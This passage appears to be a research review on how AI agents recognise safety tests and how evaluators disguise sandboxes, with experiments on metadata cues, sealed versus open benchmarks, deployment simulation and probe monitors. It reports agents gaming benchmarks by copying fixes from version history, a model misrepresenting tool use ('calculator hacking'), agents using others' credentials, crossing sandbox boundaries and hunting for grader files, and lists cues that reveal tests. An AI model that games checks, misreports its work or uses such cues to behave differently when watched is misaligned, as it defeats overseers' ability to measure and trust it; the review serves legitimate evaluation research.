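| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not in the main experiment | 1% to 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% to 7% | 2% to 3% |
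| GPT-5.5 | 1% to 6% | 0.1% to 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% to 23% | 1% to 3% |

DISH clearly helped Sonnet 4.6. The improvement for GPT-5.5 was also statistically significant, but the improvements for the other three targets were too small to distinguish from chance. DISH did not reduce how often the targets mentioned being tested. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every target on the coding seeds, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

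Using a real harness may have achieved less than expected because many of the coding seeds involved unusual, high-stakes situations, such as an opportunity for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and the auditor still had to invent a believable project and user. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested each model only in its own developer's harness, so the results don't show whether the harness needs to be familiar to the model or whether any real one would work as well.

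### Browser agents

Agents that browse the web also recognise many safety tests. *WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues) examined 4,608 runs from six models on four prompt-injection benchmarks. When asked what the runs were for, the models classified more than half of those on every benchmark as evaluations.

In the same study, attacks in the DoomArena benchmark succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often when it included an explicit statement that the agent was in an evaluation. An unrelated statement of the same length did not have this effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the fall. In this setting, a browser agent that recognises the test looks safer than it is.

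WARP also generates new tests by adding rewritten, more realistic attacks to simulated websites. The models were less likely to recognise the evaluation with these attacks than with those the same pipeline produced without rewriting. Attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time in the new tests, compared with 22.3% in DoomArena and 27.0% in WASP, another of the benchmarks. Li, Chew and colleagues also designed the attacks to be harder to resist, so the difference should not be attributed to realism alone.

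### Why realism ages

Better models tend to be better at telling tests from real conversations. In a different version of critique refinement, with eleven rounds of criticism, each target model judged its own audits. The realism win rate rose from 66% to 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 12% to 35% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3% to 11% for Opus 4.7. Haiku, the smallest of the three, usually judged the tests more realistic than real conversations even before refinement. A high win rate can therefore result from a poor judge as well as a realistic test.

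OpenAI reports in its post on measuring alignment that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look designed to test them. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Using a task from real work doesn't prevent this if a model simulates the tool results.

Ahlqvist and colleagues' results with ordinary tasks fit that pattern. They started audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared the audits with the original sessions. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither critique refinement nor DISH alone reached a win rate of 20%, and combining the two did not raise it further. AISI's simulations of ordinary tasks had been much more convincing to earlier models. The two projects used different software and different sessions, so the newer models' greater ability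 may explain only part of the difference.

### What nobody seems to have measured

None of these experiments shows how much hiding a hostname, blocking a metadata service or changing a clock helps an operator. In a Petri audit, the auditor makes up the output when a target runs `hostname`. Kissane and colleagues could improve the files and tools that the auditor described, but there was no real sandbox that could reveal its owner's name. As of early October 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed only system metadata and measured how often agents recognised the test before and after.

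AISI's experiment with OpenClaw has the most relevant method, because AISI repeatedly hid more metadata in a real sandbox. However, AISI reported what the agent discovered, not how the changes affected how often the agent recognised a test.

The closest evidence about recognition comes from *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, which looked for features that predicted whether models would regard a transcript as real. Among the agent transcripts, models were less likely to regard a session as real if it had simplified tools or placeholder paths such as `/testbed/`. This was only a correlation in a small collection of transcripts, and benchmarks that use such paths differ from real work in other ways. Nobody tested whether renaming the folder would have changed the models' answers.

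*Reward Hacking Benchmark* did test restrictions separately, but it measured cheating, not recognition. Agents exploited flaws in 6.5% of runs in the original environment. Limiting file access alone reduced this to 4.1%, and three other measures, each used alone, reduced it to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%. If each measure had cut cheating by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%. The measures therefore seem to work better together, perhaps because an agent that finds one route closed can try another.

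Other studies leave the effect of metadata uncertain because they were not designed to measure it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested whether coding agents would run untrusted code from files that take the place of ordinary Python modules. The agents worked in a sparse virtual machine with no network adapter. The paper acknowledges that the agents may have inferred that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, but it has no comparison that would show whether they did.

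### An experiment on metadata alone

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, could fill this gap. Researchers would run the agent in a real sandbox, keep the model, harness, prompt and task the same, and change only the metadata. They could make two versions of each of the seven channels that an agent can inspect, one neutral and one containing a sign of a test, such as a certificate with the evaluator's name or a variable called `EVAL_RUN_ID`.

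Existing sandboxes suggest some settings to compare. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison, checked what five products reveal about their host machines. gVisor returned "unknown" when a program requested the processor model, while programs in lightweight virtual machines could not read the disk's model or serial number. Each product gave consistent information about its hostname. An ablation could test whether agents draw any conclusion from a missing processor name, since the paper did not examine this.

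Removing one cue at a time from a leaky sandbox would give a misleading result. Suppose each of seven cues independently gives the test away in 30% of runs, and nothing else does. The researchers would then see the following:

| Sandbox | Configurations to test | Runs in which the agent recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| All seven cues present | 1 | 92% |
| Six present, one hidden | 7 | 88% |
| One present, six hidden | 7 | 30% |
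| All seven hidden | 1 | 0% |

Across the sixteen configurations, hiding a single cue lowers recognition by less than four percentage points, but any cue left visible on its own would expose nearly a third of the tests. Hiding one cue at a time therefore understates how much each can reveal. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 runs of each configuration for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two rows, but only a few dozen for the difference between the last two.

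The tasks should come from real work, as they did in AISI's comparison. Otherwise the task alone might reveal the test, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that metadata never matters. A second set of high-stakes tasks would show whether hiding metadata still helps when the request itself is suspicious.

Researchers would also need to run the ordinary tasks in the real deployment environment, to measure how much more often the agent suspects a test when it is in one than when it is deployed. Some models suspect a test even when there is none, and a change that makes an agent less suspicious everywhere does not make tests any harder to distinguish from deployment.

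No single measure of recognition would be enough, so the researchers could combine several. They could count the agent's unprompted remarks about being tested, ask it afterwards, in several different wordings, whether it thought it was being tested, and compare its transcripts with deployment transcripts for the same tasks. When counting remarks, the judge should ignore facts stated in the prompt, as *Propensity Inference* does, but include conclusions the agent drew from what it found on the machine.

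They should also record which cues the agent saw. Hiding a hostname would have no effect in runs where the agent would never have seen it. In some runs, they could ask the agent to investigate its surroundings, as AISI asked OpenClaw to do, and in others they could give it only the task. Comparing the two sets of runs would show whether a restriction prevents recognition in ordinary work or only when the agent is asked to investigate.

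## What do the restrictions cost in usefulness?

An operator who hides information to disguise a test may also hide something the agent needs for its work. The agent may then fail, guess, or take more steps to reach the same result. But a lower score doesn't prove that the restriction made the agent less useful, because the hidden information may have included the answer to the test.

### What honest work needs

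The table lists five things that ordinary technical work relies on, and what an agent can do without them.

| What the work needs | Restriction that removes it | What the agent can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions, to find out why a program fails on this machine | Masked files and neutral version strings | Guess the version, or run small tests to see which features work |
| Logs and process lists, to find a fault in a running service | Separate containers, or deleted logs | Restart the service and try likely fixes in turn |
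| Version history, to see when and why code changed | A copy of the project with a single entry in its history | Infer the reasons from the code |
| Packages and documentation from the network | Default-deny egress | Write from memory, read the source code of installed packages, or fail if a package is missing |
| The date, for anything scheduled | A false or fixed clock | Trust the clock and schedule the job for the wrong day |

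How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the task. If a fault appeared somewhere in a project's last 1,000 changes, an agent with the full history can find the change responsible in about ten tests, because each test halves the number of changes left to check. An agent without the history has to find the fault by reading the code. But an agent adding a new function may never look at the history, in which case withholding it makes no difference.

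Hiding the host's process list doesn't hinder an agent that is diagnosing a faulty service in the same container as its shell. But if the service runs in a neighbouring container, the agent can't see that it has crashed or used up its memory.

Some facts that help an agent recognise a test are rarely needed for its work. Few programming tasks depend on the name in a server's certificate, the username in a DNS setting or the label of a test run, so replacing these with neutral values probably does little to reduce the agent's usefulness.

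### Lost usefulness and lost shortcuts

A restriction makes an agent less useful if it removes something the agent would have, and could properly use, in deployment. If it removes something that exists because somebody has already solved the test problem, the agent loses only a shortcut. Either loss lowers the agent's score, and one restriction can cause both. For example, in a benchmark built from old software bugs, blocking access to a project's version history may remove both the earlier changes that any programmer would consult and the later change that fixed the bug.

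*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on training coding agents, measured how much such shortcuts can inflate a score. Liu and colleagues tested an agent based on the model Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. They ran 60 trials in an open sandbox, with the complete version history and network access, and 60 in a sealed one, with the later history removed and outside connections blocked.

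The agent solved 39 problems (65.0%) in the open sandbox and 30 (50.0%) in the sealed one. In 19 of the 39 successes, it took the answer from its environment. It found the official fix in the version history in 17 trials and fetched the project's source code over the network in 7, so in some trials it did both. An audit found no such cases in the sealed sandbox.

The drop of 15 percentage points doesn't mean the agent became less able, because it hadn't worked out the lost fixes itself. A newly reported fault has no repair in the project's history yet, so an agent that relies on finding one there would fail. The sealed score is therefore a better estimate of how often the agent can repair a fault that nobody has fixed.

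Subtracting all 19 cases from the open score would also be wrong. That would leave 20 honest successes out of 60, or 33%, but the agent solved 50% of the problems in the sealed sandbox. It had apparently copied the answers to about ten problems that it could have solved anyway.

These figures come from one model and a small sample. If the trials were independent, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The audit is stronger evidence than the difference in scores, since a split of 19 cases to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

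The paper also shows that agents can do well, and improve, in sealed sandboxes. Liu and colleagues trained two smaller models under the same isolation they used for testing. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on the original version of SWE-bench Pro. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 56.2% to 65.7% and from 31.9% to 39.6% on the same benchmarks. These results don't measure how much isolation lowers scores, because Liu and colleagues did not publish matching open-sandbox scores for these models.

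Leaving the history open during training taught the agent to search it for later changes, which is much worse than inflating a score. In one run with the 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts in which the agent did this rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, because the training rewarded it for finding those changes. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes a similar case in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. One model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks, because the agent had been reading the fixes in the version history.

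### How much honest work suffers

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger comparison by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor ran several models in its standard harness and in a strict one that replaced each project's history with a single entry and blocked network access except through a proxy for installing packages. The table shows some of the results, including those on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

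| Model and benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max), Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5, Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max), Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

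The restrictions changed the ranking as well as the scores. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, beat GPT-5.5 on the Multilingual benchmark in the standard harness but fell behind it in the strict one.

An auditing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. That leaves about 32% of all the problems solved without retrieving the fix, yet the model solved 73% in the strict harness. Like the Qwen model, it seems to have copied many fixes for problems it could have solved itself.

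The results for Opus 4.6 are the best evidence of how the restrictions affect honest work. Its score fell by less than one point on each benchmark. If these problems had required much documentation or history, its score should have dropped more, so most of the larger drops for other models probably came from losing shortcuts. However, newer models may use the web for honest work more than Opus 4.6 did, and all the models could still install packages. A benchmark of small repairs to existing code is also weak evidence about tasks such as building a program with an unfamiliar library.

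Agents don't always use an available shortcut. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues put complete solutions in agents' environments for *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026). On Terminal-Bench, they added `solution.sh` to the working folder. Agents came across it in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents in over 90% of runs saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%.

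The effect on scores varied just as widely. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the planted solutions raised the success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. An operator therefore has to read records of the runs to tell how much an open route has inflated a score.

### Closing a shortcut without losing the rest

Cursor's strict harness deletes a project's entire history during the run, so an agent can't find out when an old function changed. Liu and colleagues remove less. They leave the project at the faulty version, delete every branch, tag and link to another copy, and then erase any change that the faulty version does not depend on. This removes the official fix but keeps the earlier changes, which the faulty version builds on. It interferes very little with honest work, though some Python projects get their version numbers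 from the deleted tags.

Operators can narrow network restrictions in a similar way. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that blocks only GitHub's domains, where the fixes are easiest to find. The agent can still read manuals and query other websites. This protection is weaker because the block consists of entries in the machine's `/etc/hosts` file, which an agent with administrator rights could edit, and because other websites may carry copies of the code. The setup also keeps the original version history in a hidden folder, where an agent that searched the disk thoroughly might find it.

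Putting the answers somewhere the agent can't reach is often better still. Lu and colleagues did this with a second container, and their agent still had an ordinary Linux machine on which it could install software. An auditing model flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but none of the attempts raised the final test score. An operator can protect the answers this way without hiding anything about the machine, but has to hide more to disguise the test.

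Whether retrieving a fix counts as cheating also depends on the job. If a fault in a public library breaks a company's program, the most useful thing an agent can do may be to find and install the published fix. Jain accepts that some tests should leave the web and version history open because they measure how well an agent uses a real project's surroundings.

### What information about the machine is worth

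An experiment on Terminal-Bench 2 gives a rough idea of how much an agent gains from knowing about its machine. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. The system's most successful change was to run one command before the agent started and add the output to the prompt. The output listed the working folder, some of its files, the available memory, and the installed programming languages and package managers.

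With this summary, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% using the harness the new one was based on. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved from 33.7% to 37.6%. The summary also saved steps, because agents normally spend two to four turns finding the same information. The seven tasks that benefited needed specialised software, such as a chess engine or a bioinformatics library, that the agent couldn't assume was installed.

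For Opus 4.6, the improvement amounts to about one and a half tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to measure it, so the result probably overstates the harness's benefit. The comparison shows only how much an agent gains from getting information early. An agent that could never discover the installed software might lose considerably more.

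Engländer and colleagues found that telling agents to explore the environment before acting raised success by an average of 2.57 points across three unmodified benchmarks. Agents evidently find useful information by exploring, so a rule that penalised all exploration as probing would make them somewhat worse at their work.

An operator can partly make up for a restriction by giving the agent a summary of its environment. The summary can list the operating system, software versions, memory and available packages, but leave out the hostname, cloud provider and kernel build. The agent then needs fewer commands to get started and has less reason to look at files that would identify the owner. The summary must be accurate, because an agent that relies on a false version number may write code that doesn't run.

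### Fewer tools

Operators often give an agent only the tools and permissions its job requires, a rule called least privilege. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this rule for tools. They ran Claude Code and Codex CLI on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench and a group of computing problems, using three sets of tools: the normal set, a shell with tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool for running Python and shell code.

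Success rates differed by less than three percentage points across the three sets, but costs varied more. Compared with the cheaper of the other two sets, the single tool reduced Claude Code's costs by 24.6% on the computing problems. On the repairs, it reduced Codex's costs by 19.9% but raised Claude Code's by 14.4%. That increase could be due to chance and came mostly from runs on problems that Claude Code often failed.

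Taking away tools may matter less as models improve. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialised tools raised a coding agent's success by 10.7 points, while a more recent agent solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell.

None of these restrictions hid much from the agent, because every set of tools let it run shell commands. The experiment shows that agents can manage with fewer tools, but it doesn't show whether they can manage with less information. An operator who makes folders unreadable or hides the process list therefore can't assume that success will stay within three points.

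### Running costs and engineering time

Stronger isolation can slow an agent's commands. Under gVisor, this affects jobs such as builds that open thousands of small files. Virtual machines aren't always an alternative, because many rented servers are themselves virtual machines, and not every provider supports running one inside another.

How much a sandbox slows a whole run depends on how much of the run the agent spends executing commands. Suppose a run takes 20 minutes, with 15 spent waiting for the language model and 5 executing commands. If the sandbox makes every command take twice as long, the run takes 25 minutes, which is 25% longer. If commands account for 15 of the 20 minutes, the run takes 35 minutes, which is 75% longer. A run with a time limit may then fail even though the agent was on course to finish.

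Memory can limit how many sandboxes an operator runs at once. Liu and colleagues ran 252 containers simultaneously on the spare capacity of one training machine. They allocated more resources to the containers in total than the machine had, since few would need their full share at once. Virtual machines make this sharing harder. If each needed an extra 128 megabytes for its own kernel, 252 of them would use about 32 gigabytes before doing any work.

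Engineering time may well be the larger burden, because restrictions can fail without anybody noticing. Liu and colleagues' program for removing version history continues if one of its steps fails, so that a slow clean-up doesn't stop a run. In one training run the removal was missing, which they discovered only after 240 training steps. They now check that no branches or outside links remain. Each sandbox also tries to contact the cloud metadata service when it starts, and the run stops if the service answers.

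Disguising ordinary details can introduce faults. A folder name such as `/testbed/` may suggest a test, but programs often store their installation path. Yang and colleagues had to keep each project's Python environment at its original path because some of its scripts contained that path. An operator who renamed the folder to look more realistic would have to reinstall the software or correct every script that contained the old path.

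### When a test understates ability

A test will understate what an agent can do if the sandbox lacks something the agent will have in deployment. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. If the sandbox lacks the manuals and software that a real attacker would have, a developer might wrongly conclude that a model can't break into computer systems. The result would look the same as sandbagging, even though the model hadn't underperformed on purpose.

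Isolation can make a correct answer fail. Nine of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified have official tests that contact outside websites, for instance to post a file. These tests time out when the network is blocked, whatever the agent writes. Liu and colleagues excluded the nine problems from their scores. Counting them as failures would have capped every agent's score at 98.2%.

Unreliable test environments have a similar effect. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that instabilities in Terminal-Bench 2.0 made agents' performance look worse than it was, and that version 2.1 fixes them. The choice of harness can matter much more than such flaws. Lee and colleagues compiled results for Terminal-Bench 2 in which Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% of tasks in Claude Code, over 18 points less than in their own harness. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) recommends that testers report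 the conditions of a run with its result, since measured performance depends on the system's configuration as well as the benchmark.

Open and sealed tests can together give a range for an agent's real success rate. The open score is too high if the agent copied answers, and the sealed score is too low if the agent lost information it would legitimately use in real work. Assuming Opus 4.8 tries equally hard in both tests, its SWE-bench Pro scores imply that it should fix between 73.0% and 87.1% of comparable bugs that nobody has fixed yet. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the true figure is close to 73.0%.

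A badly restricted sandbox can also provoke the cheating that the operator wants to prevent. Lu and colleagues gave an agent a task that required access to a language model, but withheld a valid key. The agent broke the rules in seven of eight trials. When the keys worked, their auditing model flagged only five runs in the whole benchmark. In Cursor's tests, an agent couldn't reproduce a fault because somebody had already fixed it in the sandbox's version of the program. The agent concluded that a solution existed and went looking for it.

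### An experiment to price each restriction

A paired experiment could measure separately how much each restriction reduces an agent's usefulness. Researchers would run every task once with full access and once with a single restriction, keeping the model, harness and prompt the same. Each run would start from a fresh copy of the environment, which Yang and colleagues provided by storing each project in a read-only layer and discarding the agent's changes between runs.

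The restrictions to compare could include:

- hiding software versions
- hiding logs and processes outside the agent's container
- removing only the later version history
- removing the entire version history
- blocking the network except for a package proxy
- blocking the network completely
- replacing names and identifiers with neutral values
- running the sandbox in gVisor or a virtual machine.

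The tasks used to measure usefulness have to include some that need the hidden information. If no task involved a running service, for example, restricting access to logs would seem to have no effect on usefulness.

Researchers would need two similar groups of tasks to separate lost usefulness from lost shortcuts. One group would be public tasks with published answers, and the other would be private tasks whose answers the agent could not look up. Suppose that blocking the network lowers success from 80% to 66% on the public tasks and from 60% to 57% on the private ones. The three-point drop on the private tasks is lost usefulness, because the agent had no answers to copy there. If both groups need the network equally for honest work, the other 11 points of the drop on the public tasks are probably lost shortcuts. The researchers could check this by looking for copied answers in the records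 of the agent's runs.

Success rates alone could leave out much of the lost usefulness, so the researchers should also count the agent's steps and the price of each run, including machine time. Suppose an agent with full access solves 60 of 100 tasks at an average of $1.00 per attempt, and a restriction reduces this to 57 tasks at $1.15. The success rate falls by only three percentage points, but the cost per solved task rises 21%, from $1.67 to $2.02.

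Small changes in success rate are also hard to detect, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next under identical conditions. If a fifth of the tasks ended differently in the two runs, researchers would need about 1,700 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. If they used different tasks for each condition, they would need roughly 4,200 per condition. Differences in cost can be detected with far fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues found a clear difference in Codex's costs with 100 repair tasks, although the success rates were indistinguishable.

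Finally, the researchers should test the restrictions in combination. An agent without web access can often read the source code of an installed package instead of its manual, and an agent that can't read the source code can look up the manual. Each restriction alone might barely reduce the agent's usefulness, but both together might force it to guess how the package works.

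## Should a test hide its environment or match deployment?

An agent recognises a test by noticing how it differs from deployment. An operator can reduce the difference by removing clues that it is a test, adding what real work would contain, building the test from records of real work, or applying the test's restrictions in deployment too. The best method depends on what the test is for.

### Removing as much as possible

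An operator strips a sandbox by removing everything the task doesn't need and giving neutral values to the rest. This design usually takes the least work, because the operator doesn't have to know what deployment looks like or keep an invented story consistent. The same measures also help protect credentials and answers.

However, as AISI warned, an empty environment can itself signal a test. The signal is weaker the more often agents find the same emptiness in deployment. Suppose an agent finds only its task's files in 90% of tests and 15% of deployments. An empty machine is then six times as likely in a test, and finding one raises the agent's estimate of the chance that it is being tested from 10% to 40%. If deployed agents also start in fresh containers, so that 80% of deployments look just as empty, finding an empty machine raises that estimate only to 11%. Stripping the environment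 therefore suits tests of a hosted coding agent better than tests of an assistant that works on employees' laptops.

Deleting a revealing item can also delete a sign of ordinary use. If an operator removes a shell history because it contains an employee's name, the agent finds a machine that nobody seems to have used to type a command. Replacing the name and keeping the history would hide the name just as well and look less strange.

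### Adding realistic content

Realistic content can bring out misconduct that a bare test would miss. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their simulated audits more realistic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually. The model had refused in the ordinary versions of the same audits, which announced the harm openly. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped approval steps that the realistic system prompts had introduced and that a bare test would not have included.

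The main objection is that the added content has to make sense. *Deployment Awareness*, an undated essay, describes a geopolitical analyst who has to advise on a made-up crisis with trade figures that don't add up. The analyst might suspect a test, but would also struggle to give a meaningful answer, because no coherent situation fits the facts. An incoherent test can therefore be uninformative even about an agent that has nothing to hide. The operator also has to keep improving the content, since newer models notice flaws that older ones missed.

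### Using the same restrictions in deployment

An operator who controls both settings can run tests and real work on identically configured machines. The total variation distance between the two settings is then zero, so no probe of the machine alone can tell a test from real work. The operator doesn't have to make the environment look natural or invent anything.

The drawback is that the restrictions now hinder every real task too. If they add $0.15 to the price of each run, the total is $150 for 1,000 tests but $150,000 for a million real tasks. An operator should therefore start with restrictions that hardly affect the work, such as neutral hostnames, and restrictions that deployment needs anyway for security, such as keeping credentials outside the sandbox. If the deployed agent needs manuals from the web, it makes more sense to allow them in the test than to block them everywhere.

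An operator could also make a cue uninformative by adding it to deployment. If every deployment had a variable called `EVAL_RUN_ID`, an agent would learn nothing from finding one in a test. But the agent might then suspect it was being tested during real work and treat real consequences as imaginary, so leaving the variable out of both settings is safer.

Even if the machine is the same in tests and deployment, customers' tasks can still show an agent that it is deployed. Uniform restrictions are therefore much less effective against an agent that waits for proof of deployment than against one that looks for signs of a test. *Deployment Awareness* points out that to stop an agent that waits for proof, the operator would have to ensure that it can never be sure a real task is real.

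### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation, which starts from real use instead of imitating it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
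2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use it to predict how often each will occur after release.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare the results with the predictions.

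The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.2, they also compared signs of evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated ones and a set of traditional tests.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
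| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |

The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The traditional tests did much worse, and many had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

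The comparison favoured the simulation, though, because most of each simulated record was a genuine conversation and only the last reply was new. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

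The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less to changes in what users asked. With a perfectly matched environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A mismatched environment can therefore distort a result even when the prompts are real and the model doesn't suspect a test.

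### Replaying work that uses tools

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, servers and accounts outside the conversation. Reconstructing all of these is often impractical, and letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' replies. They gave this simulator four aids:

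- the original run, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any failure
- the project's code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other runs
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same run and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. They had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a stronger judge might still find differences.

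This approach can handle some questions about the machine. If the original agent ran `hostname`, the simulator can return the recorded name. But if the new agent runs a command that no earlier agent ran, the simulator has to run it in its own container or make up the output, and either might contradict the recorded replies and reveal the simulation.

### What replay leaves out

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the predictions are least certain for much of the work where a mistake would matter most.

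Outside evaluators usually have no access to such records. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat dataset instead, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat are still informative, but its chats date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did not check whether public data would work for agents.

Replay also misses rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards. This still wouldn't show how a model will use a tool that no earlier model had.

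For such cases, OpenAI uses auditor agents that keep changing the task and environment to provoke misconduct. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials and tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. The audits show what a model can be led to do, while replay gives a better idea of how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use.

### Varying the harness and holding back effects

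Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks with different tools, harnesses, logging and delays, and reporting the worst result. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs under two harnesses and 11% under a third, reporting only the 5% average would hide a problem that depends on the environment. In a test of dangerous abilities, the worst result is the highest score. Varying the harness won't help if every version contains the same clue that it is a test.

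The worst of many results also tends to look bad by chance. If an agent misbehaves 5% of the time under each of ten harnesses, and a tester runs each 100 times, the worst will typically show 8% or 9%. The tester should therefore rerun the worst harness before concluding that the harness matters.

Aonzo and colleagues also suggest shadow execution. The agent uses the same interfaces as in production, but irreversible actions wait for approval or go to a system that doesn't carry them out. A payment request, for example, might get a normal confirmation without any money moving. The tester then compares the agent's actions with those in ordinary tests. Tests that give an agent outside access need a barrier of this kind, as AISI found when an agent targeted real software developers.

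A confirmation alone may not be convincing for long. If the agent checks the account balance after the payment, the balance must show the deduction. A shadow system must therefore track every change it has confirmed to the agent.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tested customer-service agents in a similar way. The agents worked with the live definitions of the bank's tools, but tools that depend on stored data returned synthetic replies in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated runs took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and staff had to keep its formats, examples and authentication up to date. Nubank was looking for faults and did not try to disguise the test, which would probably take more work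 to do convincingly.

### Probing as a warning sign

Aonzo and colleagues advise evaluators to watch for repeated checks of system properties, timing or tool behaviour as signs of risk. Some checks are suspicious because they have nothing to do with the task. Hobbhahn, for example, reports that models have searched for files with names like `grader.py` during tests.

The purpose of most inspection is less clear. An agent debugging a slow program may list processes, read the clock and run the same command repeatedly. It would do the same things to look for a monitoring tool or a simulated server. Aonzo and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in malware analysis, where a new scheduled task might be ordinary automation or a way to keep malicious code running after a restart.

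There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for monitors that detect when an agent is probing its environment, but a made-up example shows why even a low rate matters. Suppose that in 100 of every 100,000 runs, an agent probes to find out whether it is in a test. A monitor flags 90 of those runs, but also 5% of the others (4,995 runs), so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. A stricter monitor might flag only commands that the task gives no reason for. If it caught 60 of the 100 and raised false alarms in 0.1% of the other runs, about 38% of its warnings would be correct.

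A tester can investigate a warning by repeating the task several times with different answers to the agent's query. The hostname could suggest a test in half of the runs and an ordinary company in the rest. If the agent acts the same either way, the inspection was probably harmless, or at least didn't affect the result. In deployment, stopping an agent at every warning would disrupt a lot of honest work. Aonzo and colleagues also suggest limiting the agent's permissions and checking its high-impact actions, neither of which requires the operator to know why the agent inspected its environment.

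### Do false facts make models distrust true ones?

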